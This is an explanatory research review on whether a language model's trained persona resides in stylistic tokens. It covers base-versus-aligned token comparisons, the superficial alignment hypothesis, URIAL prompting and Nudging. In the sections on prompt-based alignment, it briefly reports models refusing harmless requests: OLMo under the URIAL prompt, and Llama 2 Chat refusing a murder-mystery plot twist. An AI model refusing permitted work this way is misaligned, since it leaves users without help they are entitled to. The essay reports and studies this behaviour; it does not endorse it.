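# Is a language model's trained persona located in its stylistic words?

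## What is a trained persona, and what would it mean for it to be located in certain words?

A language model's persona is the set of traits, values and habits of expression that stay recognisable from one reply to the next. Developers train a persona into chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT after a much longer first stage of training, which does not give the model a single character. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after the later training and found that it changes few word choices, mostly greetings, transitions and disclaimers. Readers also hear a personality most easily in those words. The persona might therefore consist only of such words. It might instead run through a whole reply because such words recur, or it might exist inside the model before the model writes anything. Which of these is right depends a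 good deal on what "located" means.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a different word early in a reply changes the probabilities of everything after it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the prompt and the tokens before it.

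In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert says this usually takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert gives two models the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", and both correctly name George W. Bush. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B then runs on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, while Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in a full sentence, adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

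A base model can continue text by almost any kind of speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modeling the people in it. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

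This later training is called post-training. It usually begins with imitation, in which developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict those replies token by token. Preference or reward learning follows. People or another model judge which of two replies to a prompt is better, and training makes replies like the better one more probable. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply the reward instead. Either way, the score applies to the whole reply and doesn't show which words were responsible for it. The standard objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the model produced by imitation, so some of the similarity between earlier and later versions of a model is by design. The model produced by post-training a base model is called its aligned model, however well or badly it behaves.

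### Persona, manner and values

Researchers use "persona" loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. "Latent" means that a reader has to infer them. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because their values stay the same and because persona and situation together predict what they do.

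Style is on the list of things that persist, yet in the example the style varies. It helps to separate a persona's manner from its values. Manner is how a speaker puts things, including warmth, formality, jokes and length. Values show in what the speaker chooses when something is at stake, such as whether to help with a doubtful request or tell someone an unwelcome truth. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants for its models, makes much the same distinction. Claude may be more playful in casual talk and more precise in technical work, but its character and values should stay stable.

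Manner can also change while the decision stays the same. Character training is post-training meant to give an assistant particular traits and values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of it in *Open Character Training*, where they trained three small open models into eleven personas each. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused in one short sentence. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but every version refused. Maiya and colleagues describe this as a change of manner over content.

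The replies also differ in substance. The sarcastic model mentions legal supplements, and the protective one brings up legitimate medical uses and offers information on alternatives, none of which is in the original refusal. Worrying about someone's health changes what a speaker tells them as well as how the speaker says it.

Developers work at both levels. In *Lecture 13* of the same course, Lambert separates "features", the sequences of words that a model repeats, from "behaviors", the way those sequences link together. Developers can work on features by, for example, deleting the word "Certainly" from the training data.

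### Stylistic and content tokens

Stylistic tokens, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", shape the tone or structure of a reply, while content tokens, such as the name of a dog breed or a date, carry its facts or substance. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, gives a workable definition of style as whatever a writer could change without fundamentally altering the core meaning. It counts logical transitions as style.

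The test soon becomes hard to apply, as in this invented reply to someone who wants to get into a neighbour's locked shed: "Thanks for asking! I can't help you open someone else's lock. However, if your neighbour agrees, a locksmith can do it in a few minutes." The thanks could be cut without losing information, and "locksmith" is plainly content. "I can't" sounds like the careful tone of a polite assistant, but it is also the decision. If it were replaced with "I can", the natural continuation would be a lesson in picking locks. "However" has a similar but weaker effect. After a refusal, an alternative naturally follows it, which is why the reply mentions a locksmith.

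This also happens in replies other than refusals. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested it on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token of a reply, they swapped in other tokens that the model had considered fairly probable, let it finish the reply many times from each swap, and compared the final answers. Many replies contained "forking tokens", single tokens where a swap changed the outcome, although the researchers had expected most swaps to change only the surface of the text. Some of these tokens were punctuation marks. On one film question, the model's likely answer was the correct actress until the 34th token, when it abruptly changed to the wrong one.

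*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes similar cases from a small Llama model. In one arithmetic problem, a comma after "There are 4 friends" led to a solution that left out the birthday host, while "invited" in the same place led to the right answer. The three problems are illustrative and don't show how often this happens.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave a base model and its aligned version a problem about the total price of several dozen pastries. The base model opened with a heading, added up the three prices per dozen and got $203. The aligned model opened with "To find the total cost", worked through the items one at a time and got the correct answer, $694. Chen and colleagues count the switch from a heading mark to "To" as stylistic, and it would be on any word list, but it also started the reply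 on a different method. So the label "stylistic" describes what a token usually does, and a count of stylistic tokens will include some that determine the substance.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training mostly changes a model's surface behavior goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 chosen prompts and replies, with no preference or reward learning. The replies were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons.

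That result was striking for so little data, but a judge's preference depends partly on style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task-trained model did much better at the task, but on school mathematics GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's replies, even though a significant number of them were wrong. Such judgments favor the style that the LIMA examples taught, so they are weak evidence about what those examples didn't teach.

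The hypothesis has survived in a narrower form. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". They instead define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many hard tasks, this program is very short once it can call on a pretrained model. In their experiments, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks. They also found that getting the best performance from a model with pretraining alone could take a program of up to gigabytes, and that post-training cut this length by several orders of magnitude. Lambert reads the history similarly and calls post-training elicitation, meaning that it draws out what the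 model gained in pretraining.

Neither the original hypothesis nor the restated one settles where a persona is located. The original separates knowledge and abilities from format, and values don't fit well in either category. *LIMA* gives a small sign of this difficulty. Its training set included 13 prompts with some toxic or malevolent element, and the resulting model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the bad intent was only implied. The wording of a refusal seems easier to teach than the judgement of when to refuse, though 30 prompts is a small sample. The restated hypothesis is about an amount of information, which doesn't determine where the persona is. A hundred kilobytes could hold a set of greetings or a slight adjustment that affects every decision the model makes.

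### Three meanings of "located"

The claim that a persona is located in stylistic tokens can be about expression, sufficiency or storage.

*Expression* concerns which tokens in an aligned model's output its base model would not have written. To find them, researchers run both models over the same text and compare their predictions at each position. If nearly all the differences fall on greetings, hedges and transitions, the persona is visible in those words. Differences in which risk a reply mentions or which option it recommends would count against that. Researchers can also remove the characteristic words from finished replies and test whether a reader or a classifier still recognises the speaker.

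*Sufficiency* concerns whether the persona would appear if someone changed those tokens and left everything else in the base model alone. Only an experiment on the base model can answer this, and "left everything else alone" can mean two things. Adding "Great question!" to a finished text leaves its substance as it was. Supplying words while the base model is still writing changes the input to every later prediction, so a supplied "I can't" may lead to a whole refusal. A fair test has to look at values as well as tone, since a base model could use the assistant's greetings and still give different advice under pressure.

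*Storage* concerns the inside of the model. For each token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. It computes them for the user's question before it writes any of the reply, so a persona could already be present in them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, identifies a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from other characters a model can play. But a pattern can accompany a behaviour without producing it, so altering the internals and observing the replies gives stronger evidence. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), Loos and Eberle swap stored internal results between a fine-tuned model and its original to test whether those results are enough to produce a behaviour and whether the tuned model relies on them.

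The three can differ. Suppose post-training has made a model cautious, and the caution is already present in its activations once it has processed a risky question. The caution might show at only two places in the reply, "I can't" and "However", so a token-by-token comparison would find it in stylistic words. A base model given those same words might go on to refuse convincingly, but it might answer the next risky question if it isn't given them again.

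## What did comparing base and aligned models token by token show?

Anyone with a base model and its aligned version can check, token by token, where their choices differ. Lin and colleagues did this in December 2023 with models of about 7 billion parameters, and researchers were still using their method in September 2026. The method measures expression, meaning which words of a reply the base model would not have chosen. It gives good evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from and much weaker evidence about its persona.

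### How the comparison works

The aligned model first generates a complete reply to a prompt. It uses greedy decoding, which selects the model's most probable token at every step instead of sampling one at random.

At each position in the reply, the researchers then give the base model the prompt and the reply so far, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. They rank these tokens from most to least probable, and the place of the aligned model's token in that ranking is its base rank. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, which means both models have the same top choice. It is marginal if the rank is 2 or 3, because the base model would still produce such a token fairly often, and shifted if the rank is greater than 3.

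The aligned model writes all the text in this procedure. At each position, the base model predicts the next token from the aligned model's text so far, even where its earlier top choices differed from that text.

Lin's team also tracked the KL divergence between the two models at each position, which takes every candidate token into account. In its usual form, with P for the aligned model's probabilities and Q for the base model's, it is

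KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w)),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It grows as the aligned model puts more probability on tokens to which the base model gave little.

In this invented example, someone asks whether a dog can eat grapes, and the aligned model writes the sentence below. The number after each token is its base rank, also invented.

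> Great (40) question (1) ! (1) Unfortunately (12) , (1) grapes (1) can (3) be (1) toxic (1) to (1) dogs (1) , (2) so (2) it (1) 's (1) best (1) to (1) avoid (1) them (1) . (1)

Of the 20 tokens, 15 are unshifted, three are marginal and two are shifted. The shifted tokens, "Great" and "Unfortunately", make the sentence sound like an assistant's. "Toxic" is unshifted, so the fact was already in the base model.

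Some of the other ranks are less straightforward. "Question" has rank 1 only because it follows "Great", which a base model writing by itself would hardly ever have put there. "Can" counts only as marginal, although "can be" hedges a claim that the base model's top choice, "are", would have stated flatly. The comma after "dogs" is also marginal, but the sentence needs it to go on from a fact to a piece of advice, and the base model's top choice was a full stop. Every word from "it's best" onwards is unshifted, although a base model writing alone might have given no advice.

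### The results from 2023

Of the 1,000 prompts, 800 were ordinary requests, such as questions, writing tasks and some mathematics and coding. The other 200 were malicious requests or attempts to draw out harmful replies. On average, 77.7% of the tokens in the aligned models' replies were at unshifted positions, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three choices.

The researchers compared three pairs of base and aligned models: Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral Instruct. Llama 2 Chat's training included reward learning from human preferences. Other developers made Vicuna from Llama 2 by imitation alone, and Mistral Instruct was also trained by imitation. The researchers report that 5 to 7% of positions shifted in all three pairs, but their conclusion gives 5 to 8%, which fits better with the 7.8% implied by the overall average.

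Some words recurred at shifted positions, including "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Others were part of set phrases, such as "Thank you for reaching out", "Of course" and "Great question". "Here are some" and the numeral 1 opened lists, "sorry" and "Instead" appeared in refusals, and "Remember" introduced a closing reminder. But in a reply about the Chihuahua, the words for the breed's name, weight and length were nearly all at unshifted positions.

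The models also differed less later in the reply. KL divergence fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose until it was close to 1. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the aligned model's token in the base model's predictions was below 5.

Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mostly teaches a model the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model. The part about knowledge is well supported. If a base model gives "Chihuahua" the highest probability, later training had no need to supply it. (The text before it may have narrowed the options, but a greeting doesn't contain the name of a dog breed.)

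Llama 2 Chat's replies to these prompts averaged 247 words, so even if only 5% of positions shift, an average reply contains at least a dozen shifted positions, any of which can change what follows.

### A reply that has already begun

The main difficulty in applying this result to persona is that the base model is reading text that already has the persona in it. After "Great question! Unfortunately," the most likely continuation is more text by a friendly, careful assistant. Suppose the two models agree at the hundredth token. Training may have changed nothing that matters there, or the first 99 tokens may have been enough for the base model to pick up the assistant's manner and continue it. Under either explanation, the models would agree more and more along the reply, so the falling KL divergence doesn't show which is right.

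Lin's team point out that the base model can produce a fluent answer once it is given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". They reasonably treat this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. But the supplied words may themselves produce the persona.

The same paper reports that base models without such help may repeat the question, invent further questions or give answers that people don't find useful. ChatGPT scored replies to the 200 harmful prompts for safety, from 1 to 5. Llama 2 Chat scored 5.00, while the Llama 2 base model, with only a simple template around the question, scored 1.57. So two models can share a top choice at nearly four positions in five and still behave very differently when each writes its own reply. Giving the base model a few well-written example replies closed most of this gap.

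The two models also received different inputs. The base model received the question under a plain heading, while Llama 2 Chat received it in its official format, with instructions to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. Those instructions briefly describe a persona, so the comparison measures the combined effect of training and instructions. Giving the base model the same instructions might have removed some of the shifted positions, probably most often in the opening words.

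A smaller problem is that the curve averages by position from the start of the reply, and replies differ in length, so the later averages come only from the longer ones. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applied the base-rank test to reasoning models, divided every reply into 100 equal parts for this reason. The early concentration in the 2023 data is probably too strong to be an effect of length alone, but the exact shape of the decline is less certain.

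### What ranks leave out

A token's rank in the base model can fail to reflect a large change in its probability, as in a reply about the creator of Superman that Lin's team published. After "two American comic book", the aligned model's next word is "artists". The base model gave "artists" 13%, behind "writers" at 58% and the beginning of "creators" at 16%. The aligned model gave "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%. Training and instructions together had more than tripled the probability of a content word, but because "artists" ranked third in the base model, the test counted the position as marginal, not shifted. The KL divergence over the listed words is about 0.44.

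The two models can differ even more at an unshifted position. Suppose "However" ranks first in both, but the base model gives it 40% and the aligned model gives it 99%. If the other tokens share the remaining probability in the same proportions in both models, the KL divergence is about 0.86.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two and can't exceed about 0.69. The team looked only at positions where the divergence was above 0.1, which they considered a substantial difference. Even at those positions, about 30% of the trained model's top tokens were also the base model's top choice, and more than 80% were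 in its top three. The rank test would therefore have missed most of the positions where the models clearly differed.

Small differences in probability can also add up without changing any token's rank. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole replies is the sum of the average divergences at each position. Suppose the two models have the same top choice at all 250 positions of a reply, with a divergence of 0.04 at each. With greedy decoding, they would write the same text, and the test would show no difference. But the total divergence would be 10, so a typical reply sampled from the aligned model would be about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the base model. With ordinary sampling, the difference would appear across many replies as a few more hedges or a few fewer exclamation marks. A persona could be spread through a model's writing in this way.

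Persona training provides some evidence of this. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to be warm, impersonal, concise or thorough. For each persona, they trained one model with each of two versions of the training objective. They compared both models with a teacher, which was the original model given a description of the persona and feedback on the reply. For the impersonal persona, both models had the same top token as the teacher 80% of the time, but the first kept 81% of the probability that the teacher gave to hedging words and the second kept 76%. When they wrote their own impersonal replies, the first used 0.65 hedges per 100 words and the second used 0.51. A judge model also tended to prefer the first on requests for an impersonal answer.

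The gap is modest, and each version had only one training run. The comparison is also with a prompted teacher, so it doesn't show how far either version had moved from the untouched model. Still, two versions of a persona differed in a habit of speech that counting matching top tokens would have missed.

### Where the base model is uncertain

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) repeated the rank test on three model families: Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (27 billion) and OLMo (7 billion). They used 200 items each from a set of school mathematics problems, a general-knowledge test and Lin's collection of prompts. They wanted to find where a base model needs help, so that a small aligned model could supply a few words there.

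The base and aligned models disagreed more often when the base model was less certain. When base Llama 2 gave its top choice a probability below 0.1 on the mathematics problems, it disagreed with its aligned version more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top choice had a probability below 0.5 made up 11% of the total but more than 80% of the shifted positions.

These shifts depend partly on how evenly the base model spreads its probability across tokens. If ten possible openings each have a probability near 10%, a slight change can move one of them from eighth place to first. If the base model gives one token 95%, a rival at 2% needs a far larger change to overtake it. A shifted position may therefore be one where a small change was enough, so the number of shifted positions is a poor measure of how strongly training changed the model.

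This fits the view that alignment is superficial, because training did not have to reverse a firm prediction by the base model. It fits a deeper persona equally well, because one would expect a speaker's character to make a difference where there are many options, such as how to begin an answer or whether to add a warning. Facts and grammar leave few options in the middle of a date or a fixed phrase.

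Fei and colleagues also checked whether small and large aligned models from the same family predict similar tokens at these positions. On Lin's prompts, the large model's top token was among the small model's top three about 70% of the time for Llama 2, 60% for Gemma 2 and 47% for OLMo. The Llama and Gemma figures suggest that each family's training produces a similar way of answering across model sizes, though the OLMo result is much weaker.

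In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model either a short summary of a fictional character or a full profile of about 2,000 tokens. With the full profile, the model was confident at catchphrases, value judgements and matters the character would know about. It remained uncertain at greetings and transitions, because many different words would have suited the character. Greetings may distinguish an assistant from web text while doing little to distinguish one character from another.

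I would not lean too hard on that result.

A model can be confident about a token for reasons unrelated to the character, as when it has already written the first half of a name, but Xu and colleagues infer from this confidence that the character's profile determined the token. Their characters also have biographies and special knowledge, which a general assistant mostly lacks.

### Which words count as stylistic

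Lin's team classified the shifted words by looking at them. They listed the most frequent ones and noted that these were often discourse markers and transitions, but they did not report what share of the shifted positions were stylistic.

A list of frequent words will overrepresent style. "However" can occur in hundreds of replies on unrelated subjects, while a particular risk, place or recommendation may come up only once. If training changed 400 instances of "However" and one instance each of 4,000 different content words, "However" would top the list and none of the content words would appear on it. The published examples suggest that the real proportions are very different, but the list alone can't rule out such a case.

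Refusals are a bigger problem for the idea that persona is located in stylistic words. The researchers group "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog", the first part of "apologize", with the other stylistic tokens, and a fifth of their prompts were of a kind that invites refusal. But "cannot" also states a decision. In one of the paper's cases, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat was asked for a good twist for a murder mystery. It replied that it could not promote harmful activities, then suggested a scavenger hunt. The base model, prompted with example replies, offered ten twists. The two replies differ in judgement, even if "cannot" is classed as a stylistic word.

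The models can also differ on a word in one place and not in another, which sorting words into types beforehand would miss. In *Sparse but Critical*, "the" was among the most common words at positions where the models differed strongly, but at most of its occurrences they hardly differed.

Token-by-token comparisons can pick out content words when content changes. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without an identity in the prompt. In the strongly affected cases that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the divergence, and these were the beginnings of content items, such as film titles from a particular culture. Although the identity came from a prompt rather than from training, this finding makes the many stylistic words in the 2023 results more informative,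 because it suggests that the method doesn't produce them automatically.

Later accounts have sometimes overstated the result. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises it as showing that almost all divergence falls on markers, politeness and disclaimers, while core content tokens stay unchanged. But the Superman example contains a content word whose probability changed a lot.

It is also unclear how much of the typical style of machine-written text comes from post-training. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 stylistic features and found no statistically detectable difference in stylistic divergence across four pairs of base and tuned models. Four pairs could easily miss a moderate effect, and a base model can share many of its tuned version's habits even if it doesn't greet users. Even so, we can't conclude that a word came from post-training just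 because it is stylistic.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In *The Imitation Game* (September 2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues used the same rank test to compare training by imitation with training by reinforcement learning. They rewrote about 10,000 programming-contest problems as ordinary word problems with worked solutions, trained models on them by one method or the other, and ran the test on reasoning and mathematics problems. Nothing in the training was meant to give the models a character.

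| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted | Some of the frequently shifted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning (2023) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% | However, cannot, Here, To |
| Imitation of worked solutions (2026) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | requested, allowed, sequence, grid |
| Reinforcement learning on word problems (2026) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | count, sum, configuration, operation |

Imitation shifted nearly the same shares of tokens as in the 2023 results, but the words were quite different. Imitating assistants shifted greetings and disclaimers, while imitating puzzle solutions shifted puzzle vocabulary. So a shifted share of 5 to 8% doesn't specifically indicate a persona. Greetings probably stand out in the 2023 results because the replies used to train chat models are full of them.

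Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer token positions than imitation did, but improved the models more. On a test made from the team's own problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 41.2% correct to 44.5% after imitation and 52.2% after reinforcement learning. The share of shifted tokens is evidently a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that imitation mainly taught the surface style of the material, while reinforcement learning adjusted the reasoning. The accuracy figures give this some support, but the words give less. The team again sorted the words by inspection, counting "sequence" and "algorithm" as style or description and "configuration" and "real" as reasoning. One of their three starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, had already been post-trained, so not every comparison is with a true base model.

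*Sparse but Critical* does report this contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation. More than 98% of positions were nearly unchanged after one form of reinforcement learning, and more than 83% after a less restricted form. Imitation changed many more positions throughout the reply, with the largest differences near the start.

The same team also tested how much the few changed positions matter. They had a model trained by reinforcement learning solve competition mathematics problems, but used the base model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing about 29 tokens per reply, or 5%, lowered accuracy from roughly 25% to the base model's 8%. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a reader. The experiment used only mathematics problems, so it can't show that a persona works the same way, but it does rule out the general argument that a change to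 5% of tokens must be shallow.

### The comparison that nobody has published

None of these studies isolates a persona, because the training that turns a base model into a chat model simultaneously changes its conversation format, instruction following, refusals, use of lists and character. A cleaner test would compare a character-trained model with the same model just before its character training. Both would already be assistants, so most of the words that merely mark an assistant's reply would not show up as differences.

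No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) comes close, because its training method computes the log ratio of two models' probabilities for each token. But the second model is a teacher with the character's traits in its prompt, so the ratio measures how far the trained model still is from the teacher rather than how much training has changed it. The persona adapters of Shen and colleagues have the same limitation.

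Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas into each of three instruction-tuned models and publicly released the added weights, so the test could use 33 pairs of models from before and after character training. In their steroids example, a researcher could check where the earlier model ranked the first tokens of "Schwarzenegger" and "supplements" in the sarcastic reply, and count how often such content words were shifted compared with jokes, hedges and interjections. The researcher should give both models the same prompt and record the KL divergence along with the rank.

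The prefix would still be a problem, because any model tends to continue a sarcastic opening sarcastically. The earlier model would also have to write its own replies, so that the researcher could compare what each model recommends or warns about without the other's words in its context.

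## Can changing stylistic tokens alone give a base model a persona?

If post-training mostly changes greetings, hedges and list openings, a base model given those words some other way should behave like an assistant without post-training. Lin and colleagues tested this in the same 2023 paper, and by their scores it worked about as well as post-training. Other researchers have since supplied the words in different ways, or retrained only the last step of the model. The results are strong evidence that an assistant's manner is easy to produce, but the evidence that a particular character is equally easy to produce is much weaker, mostly because hardly anyone has measured it.

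### An assistant from a prompt

URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment", puts a fixed 1,011-token prompt before the user's question and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The prompt opens with a description, adapted from Llama 2 Chat's instructions, of the assistant as helpful, polite, honest, harmless and able to refuse controversial topics. Three questions with example answers follow. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with an engaging opening, numbered points where they suit the question, and a friendly summary.

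GPT-4 scored replies to the ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, also from 1 to 5. Averaged over these five scores and ChatGPT's safety score, Mistral 7B got 4.63 with the prompt, and its tuned version got 4.44. Llama 2 70B got 4.74 with the prompt, and its tuned version got 4.67. The weaker Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower with the prompt than its tuned version did, at 4.33 against 4.47.

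The style of the examples seems to have mattered. Llama 2 7B scored 2.90 with a bare template and 3.18 with examples that had plain answers, like "Solar energy, wind energy". But URIAL adds more than style to those plain examples. It describes the assistant's principles, and its answer about torture demonstrates judgement by comforting the user, explaining what is wrong with the idea and suggesting something constructive.

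More surprisingly, a shorter version of the prompt, which kept the description and the renewable energy answer but dropped the other two answers, still raised Llama 2 70B's safety score from 1.50 with a bare template to 4.88. An answer about renewable energy doesn't show how to treat a dangerous request, so the model must have got that from the description or from what it had learned in pretraining about the kind of speaker who writes such answers. Either way, about 540 tokens were enough to get the model to refuse. This is good evidence that the base model could already play a cautious assistant, and it fits the view that post-training selects one character from many. It is weaker evidence about stylistic words, because the prompt also explicitly describes the character.

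### Later tests of the prompt

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on nine base models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Four of the nine models are shown here.

| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
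|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The two successes from 2023 replicated on the first turn. The other seven base models scored lower with the prompt than their tuned versions did, and on the second turn all nine did. Some of the gap reflects better tuning. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the prompted base model's first-turn score barely changed, while the tuned model's rose by 1.6 points.

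The second turn matters more for persona, which has to last from one reply to the next. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn MT-Bench score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. They also compared using the same single-turn examples as a prompt and as training data. Adding more examples lowered second-turn scores when they were in the prompt but raised them when they were used for training, even though the training data had no second turns either. Trained behaviour evidently carried over to a new situation better than behaviour demonstrated in the prompt. However, MT-Bench measures the quality of answers, so a low second-turn score doesn't show that the model's voice changed.

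Lin's team picked tokens by greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which also helped URIAL. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

Zhao and colleagues came close to testing style by itself when they replaced each example answer with an answer to a different question of the same kind. This kept a suitable style but broke the link with the question. Mistral 7B v0.2 then scored 6.24 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.26, no better than with no examples (6.52 and 6.25). With the original pairs, they scored 6.99 and 6.95. This suggests that style doesn't help without fitting content, but the experiment is weak evidence for either side because mismatched pairs also teach a model to ignore the question. When the researchers showed the answers without any questions, the scores were nearly as good as with the original pairs.

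A more informative failure occurred when Fei and colleagues gave the URIAL prompt to OLMo 7B. The model mistook harmless questions for unsafe ones and refused them, and it scored zero on a puzzle about flipping coins. With the same prompt, Mistral became a fairly balanced assistant, while OLMo was far too cautious. The prompt gave both models the wording of a refusal, but they differed in when they used it.

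Lake, Choi and Durrett produced the closest imitation of a tuned model in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), using Llama 2 and Mistral. They gave the base model the tuned model's own replies as examples, along with rough hints about what the new reply should contain. With both, the base model's replies resembled the tuned model's as closely as tuned models' replies resemble each other. The base model can therefore write such replies, but the hints supplied some of the content, so the experiment can't show that style alone was enough.

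When asked 434 questions on controversial subjects, the Llama 2 base model mostly answered yes or no, while Llama 2 Chat mostly presented both sides. Whether someone takes sides is part of their character in the ordinary sense, and it affects the substance of an answer far more than a greeting does. URIAL made the base model's stance more consistent when it answered the same question several times, so a prompt can shift this behaviour too.

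### Words supplied during writing

URIAL helps the base model only before the reply starts, whereas Nudging, which Fei and colleagues built on their finding about uncertain positions, helps during the reply. The base model writes by itself until the probability of its top choice falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. About a tenth of the finished text comes from the small model, mostly formatting marks and openers such as "Great" or "Here".

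On 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, base Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8% alone and the small chat model averaged 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly above the large chat model's 56.7%. For Gemma 2 27B, the combination averaged 70.3%, against 74.4% for the tuned version. The combined models' replies to Lin's prompts scored about as well as the tuned models' replies and were much safer than the base model's.

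One of the published examples makes a good case for the superficial view. Asked whether making people change their passwords every few months helps security, the base model called it "a waste of time and money" and then invented another question. With nudging, the reply opened "As a helpful assistant", said that forced changes don't help, promised reasons and recommended strong passwords with two-factor authentication. A few supplied words had turned a curt answer into a polite and more useful one without changing its verdict.

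The small model chooses each word it supplies based on the question and the reply so far. If it supplies "Sure" after a harmless request and "Sorry" after a dangerous one, it has already made the decision to comply or refuse, which it could do because of its own post-training. Nudging therefore shows that a few words can transfer an assistant's decisions to a base model, but not that those decisions are a matter of style. A better test would insert greetings and hedges from a fixed list, chosen without looking at the question, and then check which requests the base model answers or refuses.

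Some habits of the tuned models didn't carry over to the nudged base models. In the coin puzzle, several people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top. Tuned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models tend to answer that the chance is 50%. The nudged base models largely avoided this mistake and beat the large tuned models by 19 and 31 percentage points. This habit is hardly a personality trait, though.

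Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used nudging to explain why an aligned model's replies to the same prompt are so alike. They measured variety with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over replies to a prompt, which measures how unpredictable the replies are, and N is the length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. The 70-billion-parameter base model's branching factor also fell when a small Llama 3 chat model supplied some of the words in its replies, mostly early ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment steers a model towards words such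 as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions are already narrow.

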